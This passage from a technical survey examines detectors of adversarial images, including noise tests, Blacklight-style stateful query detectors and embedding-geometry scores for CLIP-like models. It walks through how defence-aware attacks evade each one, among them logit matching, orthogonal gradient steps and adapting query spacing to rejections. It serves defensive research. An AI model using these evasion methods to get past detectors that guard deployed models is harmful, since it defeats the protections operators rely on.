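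The test caught 99.1% of adversarial images from ordinary attacks on a large CIFAR-10 network and rejected 0.2% of clean ones. On ImageNet it caught at least 99.6% with each of five networks. Roth and colleagues also tried a defence-aware attack, which averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The test still caught 71.4% of these attacks, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

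### An input that looks like a clean member of the wrong class

That attack had the wrong aim, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, worked out by looking at the two parts of the anomaly score separately. Their argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose clean cat pictures have a lead of about 8 over "dog" and lose about 1 of it to noise, and the detector rejects any loss above 3. An attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the classifier answers "cat". All of these numbers are invented:

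| Altered picture of a dog | Lead of "cat" | Average lead under noise | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside "cat" | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 | Rejected |
| As deep inside "cat" as possible | 40 | 28 | 12 | Rejected |
| As deep as possible, optimised under noise | 40 | 34 | 6 | Rejected |
| With the scores of a clean cat picture | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |

An attack that places a picture just inside the wrong class fails because noise easily moves it back across the boundary. If the picture is further in, noise of the same size leaves the answer at "cat", as it would for a clean cat picture. But the detector measures the top class's lead over the other classes, and an attack that only maximises this lead pushes it far above that of any clean picture. Noise then reduces the lead by a large amount. Averaging over noisy copies makes this drop smaller but still leaves the lead abnormally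 high. The attacker therefore has to place the picture about as deep inside the wrong class as a clean picture of that class would be.

Roth and colleagues had already measured the average distance to the nearest decision boundary, which was 0.37 for their adversarial images and 0.27 for clean ones, so the standard attack was pushing images farther past the boundary than it needed to. They correctly took the figures as evidence that the detector wasn't just picking up inputs close to a boundary, but the figures also suggested that an attacker could use adversarial images closer to the boundary.

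Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image $x_c$ from another class and minimised

$$\bigl\|Z(x')-Z(x_c)\bigr\|_2^2$$

within a bound of 8/255. This objective doesn't contain the detector at all. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A more expensive version of the defence, with ten kinds of noise, caught 10%, because each separate test has to be more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate down. Matching the scores under noise as well brought detection to 0%.

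Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently developed nearly the same attack. They made adversarial images whose scores, with and without noise, matched the average scores of clean images in the target class. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test caught at most 2.2% of these images, fewer than the 5% it would have caught by rejecting inputs at random.

They then tried to repair the detector by training a small neural network on the new adversarial images. It caught 62.7% of them, but detection fell to 1.7% once the attacker optimised against that network too. Training the detector repeatedly against fresh attacks left detection at 2.9%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits can't support a robust detector, though their evidence covers only one ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching another class's logits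 is hard on a classifier trained on adversarial examples, and they leave open how well the noise test would work on such a classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the noise test and twelve other defences, all from leading machine-learning conferences. By then researchers were following the advice of 2017, and almost all of the thirteen papers included some attack that took the defence into account. Often, though, they reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence but didn't suit the new one.

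### When the two gradients conflict

If the detector depends on an image's scores, the attacker only needs to copy those of a clean image. Against other detectors the attacker usually needs the combined objective, and the weight $\lambda$ of its detector term is hard to choose. If $\lambda$ is too low, the detector rejects the result, and if it is too high, the search produces an image that the detector accepts but the classifier still labels correctly. The best value may also change during a single search.

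Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, meaning that the attacker uses part of the permitted change on a condition that is already met while the other remains unmet. Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, drops the weighted sum. At each step, the attack follows the model's gradient if the model doesn't yet give the target label, and the detector's gradient if it does.

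The steps may still undo each other, as they can in the two-pixel model from the first section. That model classifies a picture as "dog" when $f(x)=2x_1+x_2-1.6$ is positive, and the detector rejects a picture when $|x_1+x_2-1|$ exceeds 0.04. Suppose the search started at $(0.5,\,0.5)$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and has reached $(0.515,\,0.515)$. The detector accepts this picture because its score is 0.03, but $f$ is −0.055, so the model still classifies it as "cat".

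A step of 0.02 times the model's gradient, $(2,1)$, leads to $(0.555,\,0.535)$, where $f$ is +0.045 and the anomaly score is 0.09. The model now classifies the picture as "dog", but the detector rejects it. The gradient of the anomaly score is $(1,1)$, so the attacker lowers both pixels by 0.03 to reach $(0.525,\,0.505)$. This returns the score to 0.03, but it also lowers $f$ to −0.045, which is 0.01 higher than before the two steps, and the classification returns to "cat".

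The second remedy is to remove from one gradient its component along the other. For a model gradient $u$ and a detector gradient $v$, what remains is

$$u_\perp=u-\frac{u\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v=(2,1)-\frac{3}{2}(1,1)=(0.5,\,-0.5)$$

Moving in this direction raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount. The sum of the pixels, and therefore the anomaly score, stays the same while $f$ keeps rising. A single step of 0.17 times this vector reaches $(0.6,\,0.43)$, where $f$ is +0.03 and the score is still 0.03, so the attack has succeeded within the bound.

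In a real network the detector's score stays only approximately constant, because the gradients change as the attack changes the image. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves nothing. This is unlikely for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values and so 3,071 independent directions perpendicular to the detector's gradient, compared with only one in the two-pixel case.

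Bryniarski and colleagues tried both remedies on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The first plants "honeypot" patterns in the classifier during training, in the hope that attacks will drift towards them, and then looks for their traces in the neurons' activity. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the activity of certain layers. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's answer with that of a twin that receives a transformed image. The last one borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures, and examines differences between neighbouring pixels. An attack counts as successful if the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepts the image:

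| Detector | Inventors' own tests | Selective, 5% false positives | Orthogonal, 5% false positives | Better of the two at a larger bound, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 62% |

The first three columns of results use a bound of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last uses 0.031, or about 8/255. At the larger bound and a 5% false positive rate, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. At a 50% false positive rate, an altered image passes only if the detector rates it cleaner than the median clean image, and most altered images still passed.

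Removing the shared component didn't always help. On Dense Layer Analysis at the small bound, it succeeded less than half as often as selective steps. Most of the gain over earlier attacks seems to come from no longer working on a condition already met. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network. They also warn against using their method as a standard test without adapting it to the defence.

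### Hard to satisfy, or just hard to search

An attack can fail because hardly any input satisfies both conditions, or because the search can't find the inputs that do. Only the first kind of failure gives the defender a lasting advantage. With the two-pixel detector at $\varepsilon=0.05$, no picture satisfies both conditions, so every attack fails. Now suppose the defender rounds the anomaly score to the nearest 0.1 and keeps the threshold at 0.04. This weakens the detector, because scores between 0.04 and 0.05 round down to zero and it accepts those inputs as well as everything it accepted before. But its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows gradients may do worse against it than against the original.

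k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 defence for classifiers, deliberately makes the gradient unreliable. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which values survive and make the output jump, so the gradient at one point gives almost no information about nearby points. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with training on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Training on adversarial examples gives real protection on its own, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the classifier less robust.

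The dropout detector of 2017 switches off random neurons, repeats the classification and rejects inputs whose classifications vary. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with their eleventh-class method, it still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Its anomaly score comes from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight on the score suited the whole search. They replaced the score with a simpler requirement that many copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, all return the target label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, which showed that the 60% detection rate had been a product of the poor objective. The detector still made attacks harder, because even the improved attack needed a change about five times as large on CIFAR-10, though people still couldn't see it.

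A few checks help to tell the cases apart. An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't, a search with many steps should do at least as well as a search with one, and almost any attack should succeed when the perturbation bound is very large. Tramèr and colleagues saw the last check fail in another of their thirteen defences, where the inventors' attacks didn't bring accuracy to zero even at bounds they call unreasonably large. These checks would not have exposed the problem with the noise test, where the search worked but the attacker was searching for the wrong thing.

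### A detector from 2026

Some inventors now test their own detectors against defence-aware attacks. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses a practical problem with detectors that rely on a classifier's inner layers, which stop working when the owner replaces the classifier. It takes vectors from four stages of the classifier, computes their similarities to one another, and feeds both the vectors and the similarities to a small network that produces the anomaly score. When the classifier changes, this small network stays the same. The owner trains only the parts that convert the new classifier's features into the form the small network takes as input, using the old classifier as a guide.

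The tests of GraphRectify covered three image sets and three changes of classifier, with four attacks at a bound of 8/255. All four attacks optimise against the classifier and the detector at once. They reduced the classifiers' accuracy from 85% to about 9%, so they worked against the classifiers. GraphRectify had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier and 0.299 for the old detector without adaptation. With only 1% of the new training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, with an AUC of 0.789 against GraphRectify's 0.764.

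These figures support the claim that an owner can reuse a detector, but are much less informative about security. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify was right 70.8% of the time, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far report no detection rate at a low false positive rate.

The attacks may also have done too little to evade the detector. The one-step attack evaded GraphRectify best, with an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.912 for the longest search, which took 100 steps. Perturbation waste could explain this. All four attacks add the classifier's loss and the detector's loss with equal weight, and in three of them, including the 100-step search, the classifier's loss can keep rising long after the label has changed. Extra steps might then make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer, and the resulting images would resemble the adversarial examples on which the detector had trained. Vashagh and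 Razavi-Far list stronger defence-aware attacks as future work. Attacks with selective or orthogonal steps would be obvious first ones to try, and Bryniarski and colleagues have published their code.

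## Comparing each query with earlier queries

Nearly all the detectors so far judge each input on its own. An attacker who can only send queries has to find the perturbation by sending many slightly different versions of one picture, and this series is further evidence of an attack. A stateful detector stores earlier queries, so it can detect the series and block it before the attacker has a working adversarial example.

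The two-pixel model from the first section shows why an attacker's queries are so alike. An attacker who can't compute the gradient of $f(x)=2x_1+x_2-1.6$ can send $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(0.51,\,0.5)$ and compare the results, −0.1 and −0.08. A rise of 0.02 for a change of 0.01 gives the correct slope of 2 for the first pixel. Replacing the second query with $(0.8,\,0.5)$ would give the same slope in this model, but in a neural network the slope changes from point to point, so distant queries give a poor estimate. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) reports that in eight query-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

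*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presented an earlier detector that kept a separate history for each account and banned accounts whose queries were too similar. An attacker can get around a ban by opening another account. In one example from Li and colleagues, an attacker who kept switching accounts finished the attack with 322 answers and only six rejections.

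### How Blacklight recognises a repeated picture

Li and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, keeps one query history for all accounts. Comparing a new ImageNet picture with a million stored ones pixel by pixel took them 23 minutes, so Blacklight stores a short fingerprint of each picture instead.

Blacklight begins by rounding each colour value. It divides the value by 50 and drops the remainder, so the row 12, 60, 130, 131, 210, 90 becomes 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1. An attacker's variant of this row, 17, 55, 134, 126, 213, 85, gives the same result. Before dividing, Blacklight adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each value, wrapping round at 255. The salt prevents the attacker from working out which values are close to a rounding boundary.

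Blacklight then arranges the rounded values in one line and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs for a CIFAR-10 picture. It converts each run into a hash, a long number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The fingerprint is the top 50 hashes in numerical order. Two versions of a picture that share most of their hashes will also share most of their top 50. Blacklight looks up each of the 50 in a table of stored hashes and flags the query if any single earlier query shares more than 25 of them. With a million stored fingerprints, this takes 4 to 8 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 50 milliseconds to classify it.

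An earlier version of the paper, by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), gives an upper bound on the probability of a match. If two pictures have $N$ hashes each and differ in $D$ of them, the bound is the chance that more than 25 of 50 randomly drawn hashes are shared ones:

$$Q^{+}(D)=\sum_{k=26}^{50}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}}$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture, this is over 99.9% when a quarter of the hashes differ, about 44% when half do, and less than 0.01% when three quarters do. Li and colleagues measured rates close to the bound. Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 runs, under 1% of the total, so ordinary attack queries match almost perfectly.

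When Blacklight finds a match, it rejects the query without answering it. It doesn't ban the account, because a determined attacker has other accounts and a false alarm would lock out an innocent user.

In the 2022 tests, Blacklight detected all eight attacks on all four image sets every time. It needed an average of two to eight queries to detect an attack, or 18 to 42 for the slow Boundary attack. The attacks on CIFAR-10 had succeeded at least 89% of the time without Blacklight, using about 1,000 to 67,000 queries. None succeeded within 100,000 queries once Blacklight was in place, even though the attackers continued after each rejection.

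Blacklight's false positive rate was 0.37% on a million ImageNet pictures and 1.74% on frames from videos of celebrities. Li and colleagues had removed exact duplicates from the video frames, but real users do send the same picture twice, and Blacklight would reject the second copy.

Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against attackers who knew how it worked. Changing one rounded value in every run of 20, or about 5% of the values, changes all the hashes. Attackers who knew the exact settings evaded detection this way but never produced an adversarial example. According to Li and colleagues, the changes were so large that the answers no longer helped the search.

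### Rejections as feedback

The defence forces that choice on the attacker only if queries far enough apart to avoid detection are too far apart for their answers to guide the search.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing which detector is in use. The attacker sends some queries at a trial distance from the current picture and counts the rejections. If there are too many, the attacker increases the distance, and otherwise reduces it, until the search finds the smallest distance at which most queries are accepted. The attack then proceeds at that distance, and the attacker replaces each rejected query with a new one drawn at random.

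Feng and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks and tried each on 100 images per image set. Against Blacklight, the unmodified attacks, which stopped at the first rejection, had never succeeded. The modified ones did much better:

| Attack | Aim | Success on CIFAR-10 | Queries | Success on ImageNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | A chosen label | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
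| HopSkipJump | A chosen label | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | A chosen label | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| Square | Any wrong label | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Any wrong label | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | Any wrong label | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks. SurFree reached 79% success on CIFAR-10 just by replacing rejected queries, without searching for the right spacing. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against Blacklight that way.

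These attackers probably succeeded where those of Li and colleagues failed because they enlarged changes that their attack already relied on. The earlier attackers added changes on top of the queries they needed, which made the answers noisier. An attack such as NES estimates the slope from random changes of known size, so larger changes make the estimate rougher but still usable.

Stricter settings didn't stop the attacks on Blacklight. When Feng and colleagues lowered the overlap required to flag a query from half of the hashes to 30%, false positives rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The attacks had automatically moved their queries further apart. When Blacklight ran together with another stateful detector, attacks still succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyze the conflict between detection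 and false positives formally in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, and derive upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures.

Blacklight made attacks more expensive. On CIFAR-10, the NES attack needed about 900 queries without a detector and 1,500 with Blacklight. But Feng and colleagues estimated that, at commercial services' prices, the extra cost per adversarial example was under a dollar in that case and about 18 dollars in the most expensive case.

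### Looking for a pattern in the answers

A detector can flag queries that are farther from earlier queries if it has another way to clear the harmless ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's soft labels, which are the probabilities it gives to each class. The detector first collects similar queries, then checks whether their probabilities drift as they would during an attack.

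For the collecting stage, Lee and colleagues define the distance between two pictures as the smallest distance between any piece of one and any piece of the other:

$$D(x,y)=\min_{x'\in S_x,\;y'\in S_y} d(x',y')$$

$S_x$ and $S_y$ contain all pieces of a fixed size, and $d$ is an ordinary distance. Two pictures therefore count as close if they share one region, even when the rest differs. Computing this exactly is too slow, so the detector compares a random sample of pieces after rounding their values. It rounds in steps of 80, more coarsely than Blacklight, and sometimes rounds a value up at random to confuse an attacker probing it.

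Once 15 or more similar queries have accumulated, the detector takes the class predicted for the first and follows the probability of that class through the series. In an attack each query depends on earlier answers, so neighbouring probabilities tend to be related. The Ljung–Box test measures this with

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

where $n$ is the number of queries, $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between each probability and the one $k$ places before it, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. The detector flags the series if unrelated values would give such a large $Q$ less than 2.5% of the time.

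In one test, Lee and colleagues used 100 series of queries from five attacks and 300 harmless series of random pictures, noisy copies of one picture, or successive camera frames. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the new detector flagged every attack and no harmless series. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but flagged 197 of the harmless series on CIFAR-10 and 190 on ImageNet, including nearly all those from cameras. These rates are far higher than the 1.74% of video frames flagged in the 2022 test, probably because a fixed camera shows the same background in every frame.

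The result is an improvement for harmless pictures that resemble each other, but it doesn't establish a false positive rate near zero, because the test is set to flag about 2.5% of series with no pattern. Harmless camera footage can also have a pattern. If someone walks slowly towards a camera, the probability of "person" may rise steadily.

Lee and colleagues also hid attack queries in a longer stream of harmless ones. The new detector found nearly all of them, with an average false positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight. But they define this rate in one place as the share of harmless queries that were flagged and in another as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so the 6% is hard to compare with figures for other detectors.

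There is less evidence on adaptive attacks. Lee and colleagues ran the method of Feng and colleagues against only the collecting stage, using the HopSkipJump and Boundary attacks. They tested 20 pictures from each image set, with at most 50,000 queries per picture, and neither attack ever succeeded. The attacker had to space queries about twice as far apart as for Blacklight.

This failure is weak evidence on CIFAR-10, because the same attacks also failed every time against ordinary Blacklight. Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% against it, so the attacks in the new test were evidently weaker. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence, because HopSkipJump beat Blacklight on 35% of pictures and Boundary beat it on 55%. Even so, no success in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

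The limit of 50,000 queries was also low. With no detector, Lee and colleagues needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries for HopSkipJump and 30,000 to 35,000 for Boundary. A detector that only doubled the number of queries Boundary needed would have appeared unbeatable. They concede that their result doesn't rule out successful attacks, but say these would need significantly more queries.

The random rounding may not have helped. Both attacks failed just as often with ordinary rounding, and the attacker settled on a slightly smaller spacing when the rounding was random.

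In their discussion, Lee and colleagues go beyond these measurements. They write that the adaptive attack produces adversarial examples but only with a great deal of noise, which doesn't fit the 0% success rate in their own results. They then argue that any other adaptive attack would need similarly heavy noise, which is a prediction about attacks nobody has tried. The adaptive attacks they ran did not include NES, which had beaten Blacklight on 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures and every ImageNet picture.

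They also did not test an attack on the soft-label stage. The Ljung–Box test depends on the order in which queries arrive, which the attacker chooses. Many attacks send a group of random variations and average the answers, so the order within a group does not affect the attack. Whether rearranging the queries within a group would hide the drift is an open question, but it would be easy to test.

### Attacks with little or no search

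The two-stage detector needs at least 15 similar queries, and some attacks succeed with fewer. When Feng and colleagues combined the Square attack with random shifts, rotations and zooms, it fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by Blacklight on 33% of pictures, after an average of two queries. Any wrong label counted as success, which made the task easier, but a detector that waits for a long series would have had too few queries to work with.

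An attacker can prepare the adversarial example on a substitute model and send it only once. Every stateful detector will accept it because no earlier query resembles it, although a detector that examines the picture itself might flag it. If the attempt fails and the attacker starts refining the picture through further queries, the similarity between those queries makes the attack detectable. Li and colleagues tested two such mixed attacks and detected both after two queries on average.

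None of these researchers claims to stop an attacker who prepares an adversarial example in advance and submits it in a single query. Chen, Carlini and Wagner meant their detector to work alongside a defence against transferred examples, and Li and colleagues likewise suggest pairing Blacklight with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several models. Feng and colleagues treat transferred examples as a separate problem. This limitation is especially serious for shared embeddings, because attackers have white-box access to ImageBind and a service built on it would receive only the finished illusion.

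## Local dimension, neighbours and covariance in vision-language models

A service that receives only a finished illusion has no series of queries to examine, but it can compare the illusion's embedding with stored embeddings of clean photographs. The simplest comparison is distance, but distance alone can miss an embedding that is no farther from the clean average than clean embeddings are and lies in a direction where they are rare.

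Suppose clean embeddings have a total variance of 0.3 around their average, divided evenly among 100 directions. Each direction has a variance of 0.003 and a standard deviation of about 0.055. A clean embedding typically lies $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, from the average, because small deviations in 100 directions add up. An embedding that deviates by 0.55 in only one of these directions is equally far from the average, but it is ten standard deviations out in that direction. The covariance matrix makes this deviation detectable because it gives the variance in every direction and how the directions vary together.

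### Turning covariance and neighbours into scores

The usual score based on covariance is the Mahalanobis distance. For an embedding $z$, a clean average $\mu$ and a clean covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$d_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance divides the deviation in each direction by that direction's standard deviation before combining them. This isn't enough in the example because all 100 standard deviations are equal, so the score is the ordinary distance divided by 0.055, or about 10 for both a typical clean embedding and the odd one. A detector would have to examine the right direction separately to tell them apart.

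The Mahalanobis distance helps when the variances differ. Suppose the embedding has 924 further directions in which clean photographs vary with a standard deviation of only 0.001. An attack that shifts the embedding by 0.02 in one of these directions barely changes its ordinary distance from the average. But the shift is 20 standard deviations, so it adds 400 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If clean embeddings follow a normal distribution, their squared distance averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45.

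*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used Mahalanobis distance to build a detector for classifiers. At each layer of the network, the detector finds the class whose average is nearest by this measure. It then changes the input slightly to reduce that distance, measures the distance again and combines the results from all layers into one score.

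Kernel density instead asks how many clean embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_n$ lie close by:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $h$ determines how close a clean embedding must be to add much to the sum. With $h=0.1$, a clean embedding at a distance of 0.1 adds 0.61, and one at 0.3 adds only 0.01. A low density suggests an adversarial input. Carlini and Wagner defeated this density score on MNIST in 2017. A nearest-neighbour score is simpler because it uses only the distance to the closest few clean embeddings.

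Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density and distance can both miss something. They give an example of two points that each have 50 neighbours within the same radius, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. What differs is how the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples it, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^m$. Local intrinsic dimensionality is the value of $m$ that fits the growth around one point. If $F(r)$ is the share of the data within distance $r$, it is the limit of $rF'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. From the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, Ma and colleagues estimate it as

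$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an estimated dimension of 1.7. Four neighbours at 0.7, 0.85, 0.93 and 1 give 6.8. The second estimate is higher because the distances are bunched near the largest one, as expected in many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The two points in the example by Ma and colleagues have estimated dimensions of 1.53 and 4.36.

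They expected adversarial examples to have the higher dimension. Clean images of one kind should lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, while a perturbation can move an image in any direction, so it usually moves the image off that surface. The perturbed image's neighbours then come from several such surfaces, which together span more dimensions. Experiments supported this. On CIFAR-10, a detector that combined the estimated dimensions from all layers had an AUC of 0.989 against a strong optimisation attack, compared with 0.914 for kernel density. It needed only 100 clean images for each comparison.

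Ma and colleagues also tried a defence-aware attack on 1,000 images from each of three image sets. The attack failed at least 95.7% of the time when the detector used one layer, and it always failed when the detector used all layers. But in the second test the attacker still optimised the dimension at only one layer, so the attack did not target the all-layer detector.

Attacks that ignored the score did better. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied how confidently the classifier gave the wrong answer, and also made adversarial examples on a different network. They report limitations in both tests and found the dimension ineffective for the transferred examples. An attacker who knows the detector can use either method, so the failures that Ma and colleagues observed are better evidence that the attack searched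 poorly than that the detector is secure.

### The same scores on image and text models

GeoDetect, a detector published in July 2026, applies these scores to vision-language models such as CLIP, which process images and text together. It compares an input's embedding with those of a small batch of clean inputs, using local dimension, neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance or kernel density.

Its inventors first looked at how many directions the embeddings use. One of their measures is the effective rank. It takes the singular values of the matrix of embeddings, which give the strength of each independent direction, and divides them by their sum to get shares $p_i$. The effective rank is

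$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Four equally strong directions have an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give only 1.2. Vision-language models had lower values than ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on labels. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because it corrects for embedding size only by dividing effective rank by the logarithm of the number of dimensions. On that scale a model with 512 dimensions can't exceed 82, while one with 2,048 can reach 269. A second measure, of how evenly the embeddings point in all directions, gave a similar result, but it also changes if the whole cloud of embeddings sits to one side of the origin.

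Adversarial images provide more direct evidence. On CLIP with a ResNet image encoder, their embeddings had more of their length in the directions that clean embeddings use least. Approximating them with only the ten strongest clean directions also produced larger errors than it did for clean embeddings. A score that accounts for unusual directions should therefore work, at least while the attacker has no reason to avoid them.

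It did work well against attackers who ignored the detector. With a perturbation bound of 8/255, all four scores had an AUC between 0.966 and 1.000 across five image sets on that version of CLIP. When the neighbour score caught 95% of the altered images, it rejected at most 1.6% of the clean ones.

Results varied more on ALBEF, a model with separate image and text encoders and a further encoder that fuses their outputs. For attacks on the fused embedding, using ImageNet images, the AUC was 0.814 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.788 for local dimension, 0.668 for kernel density and 0.519 for the neighbour score. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

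### What happened when the attack included the score

In GeoDetect's defence-aware test, the attacker maximised its usual loss minus 0.1 times the anomaly score. The attacker knew the model, the type of score and how the defender set the threshold, but compared the altered image with a different batch of clean images from the one the detector used. The model's task was to match images with texts from Flickr30k and COCO, two collections of captioned photographs. The table gives the AUC for attacks on the image alone. TCL is another model that fuses images and text.

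| Model and image set | Neighbour score, attack ignores it | Neighbour score, attack includes it | Local dimension, attack ignores it | Local dimension, attack includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a ResNet, Flickr30k | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.985 | 0.838 |
| CLIP with a ResNet, COCO | 1.000 | 0.745 | 0.995 | 0.931 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer, Flickr30k | 1.000 | 0.612 | 0.994 | 0.316 |
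| CLIP with a vision transformer, COCO | 1.000 | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.838 |
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | 0.998 | 0.514 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| ALBEF, COCO | 0.985 | 0.715 | 0.918 | 0.899 |
| TCL, Flickr30k | 0.961 | 0.513 | 0.909 | 0.772 |
| TCL, COCO | 0.980 | 0.742 | 0.893 | 0.887 |

GeoDetect's inventors conclude that it remains robust and still distinguishes altered images reliably. That's hard to accept for the neighbour score, which was close to guessing on ALBEF and TCL with Flickr30k. Even at an AUC of 0.678, a clean image looks more suspicious than an altered one in about a third of random pairs.

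Their claim fits local dimension better, because its AUC stayed above 0.7 in seven of the eight cases. The exception is CLIP with a vision transformer on Flickr30k, where an AUC of 0.316 means that altered images usually got cleaner scores than genuine ones. The attack pushed the score lower than it needed to, so it probably wasted part of the permitted change. A defender could also reject unusually low dimensions, but an attacker who knew this could aim for the middle of the clean range.

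The higher figures may not reflect a stronger detector. When the attack on ALBEF targeted the fused embedding, including the detector in the loss raised the AUC of local dimension from 0.743 to 0.898 on Flickr30k and from 0.799 to 0.923 on COCO. On TCL, the AUC rose from 0.847 to 0.918 on Flickr30k and from 0.840 to 0.946 on COCO. An informed attacker can always set the weight of the detector term to zero and run the uninformed attack, so a good search should never do worse than that. The defence-aware tests on these two models also used batches of 32 images instead of 64 and half as many neighbours, which may explain some of the rise. But a weak attack is the more likely explanation, because Ma and colleagues found that larger batches can improve detection by local dimension, so the smaller batches would be expected to lower the AUC.

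Local dimension is awkward to optimise because the gradient changes abruptly when one clean image replaces another among the altered image's nearest neighbours. The estimate also depends on which clean images are in the batch. An attacker could average the score over many batches, much as Sitawarin and colleagues averaged over random alterations, and search for a suitable weight instead of fixing it at 0.1. GeoDetect's inventors also ran Bryniarski and colleagues' selective attack and report that the detector remained robust. They also describe the results in the table as robust, so this claim is weak evidence without the figures.

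The AUC could also make the detector look weaker than it is, because it doesn't measure how many altered images still misled the model. An attack that puts too much weight on evading the detector could get a low anomaly score but fail to fool the model. Counting the images that both fool the model and pass the detector, with the detector set to a low false positive rate, would settle this.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, ran separate defence-aware tests that included Mahalanobis distance and kernel density. They used CLIP with a vision transformer and three attacks, one of which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colour values. These are the average AUCs:

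| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Kernel density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
| Local dimension | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Their own detector | 0.793 | 0.838 |

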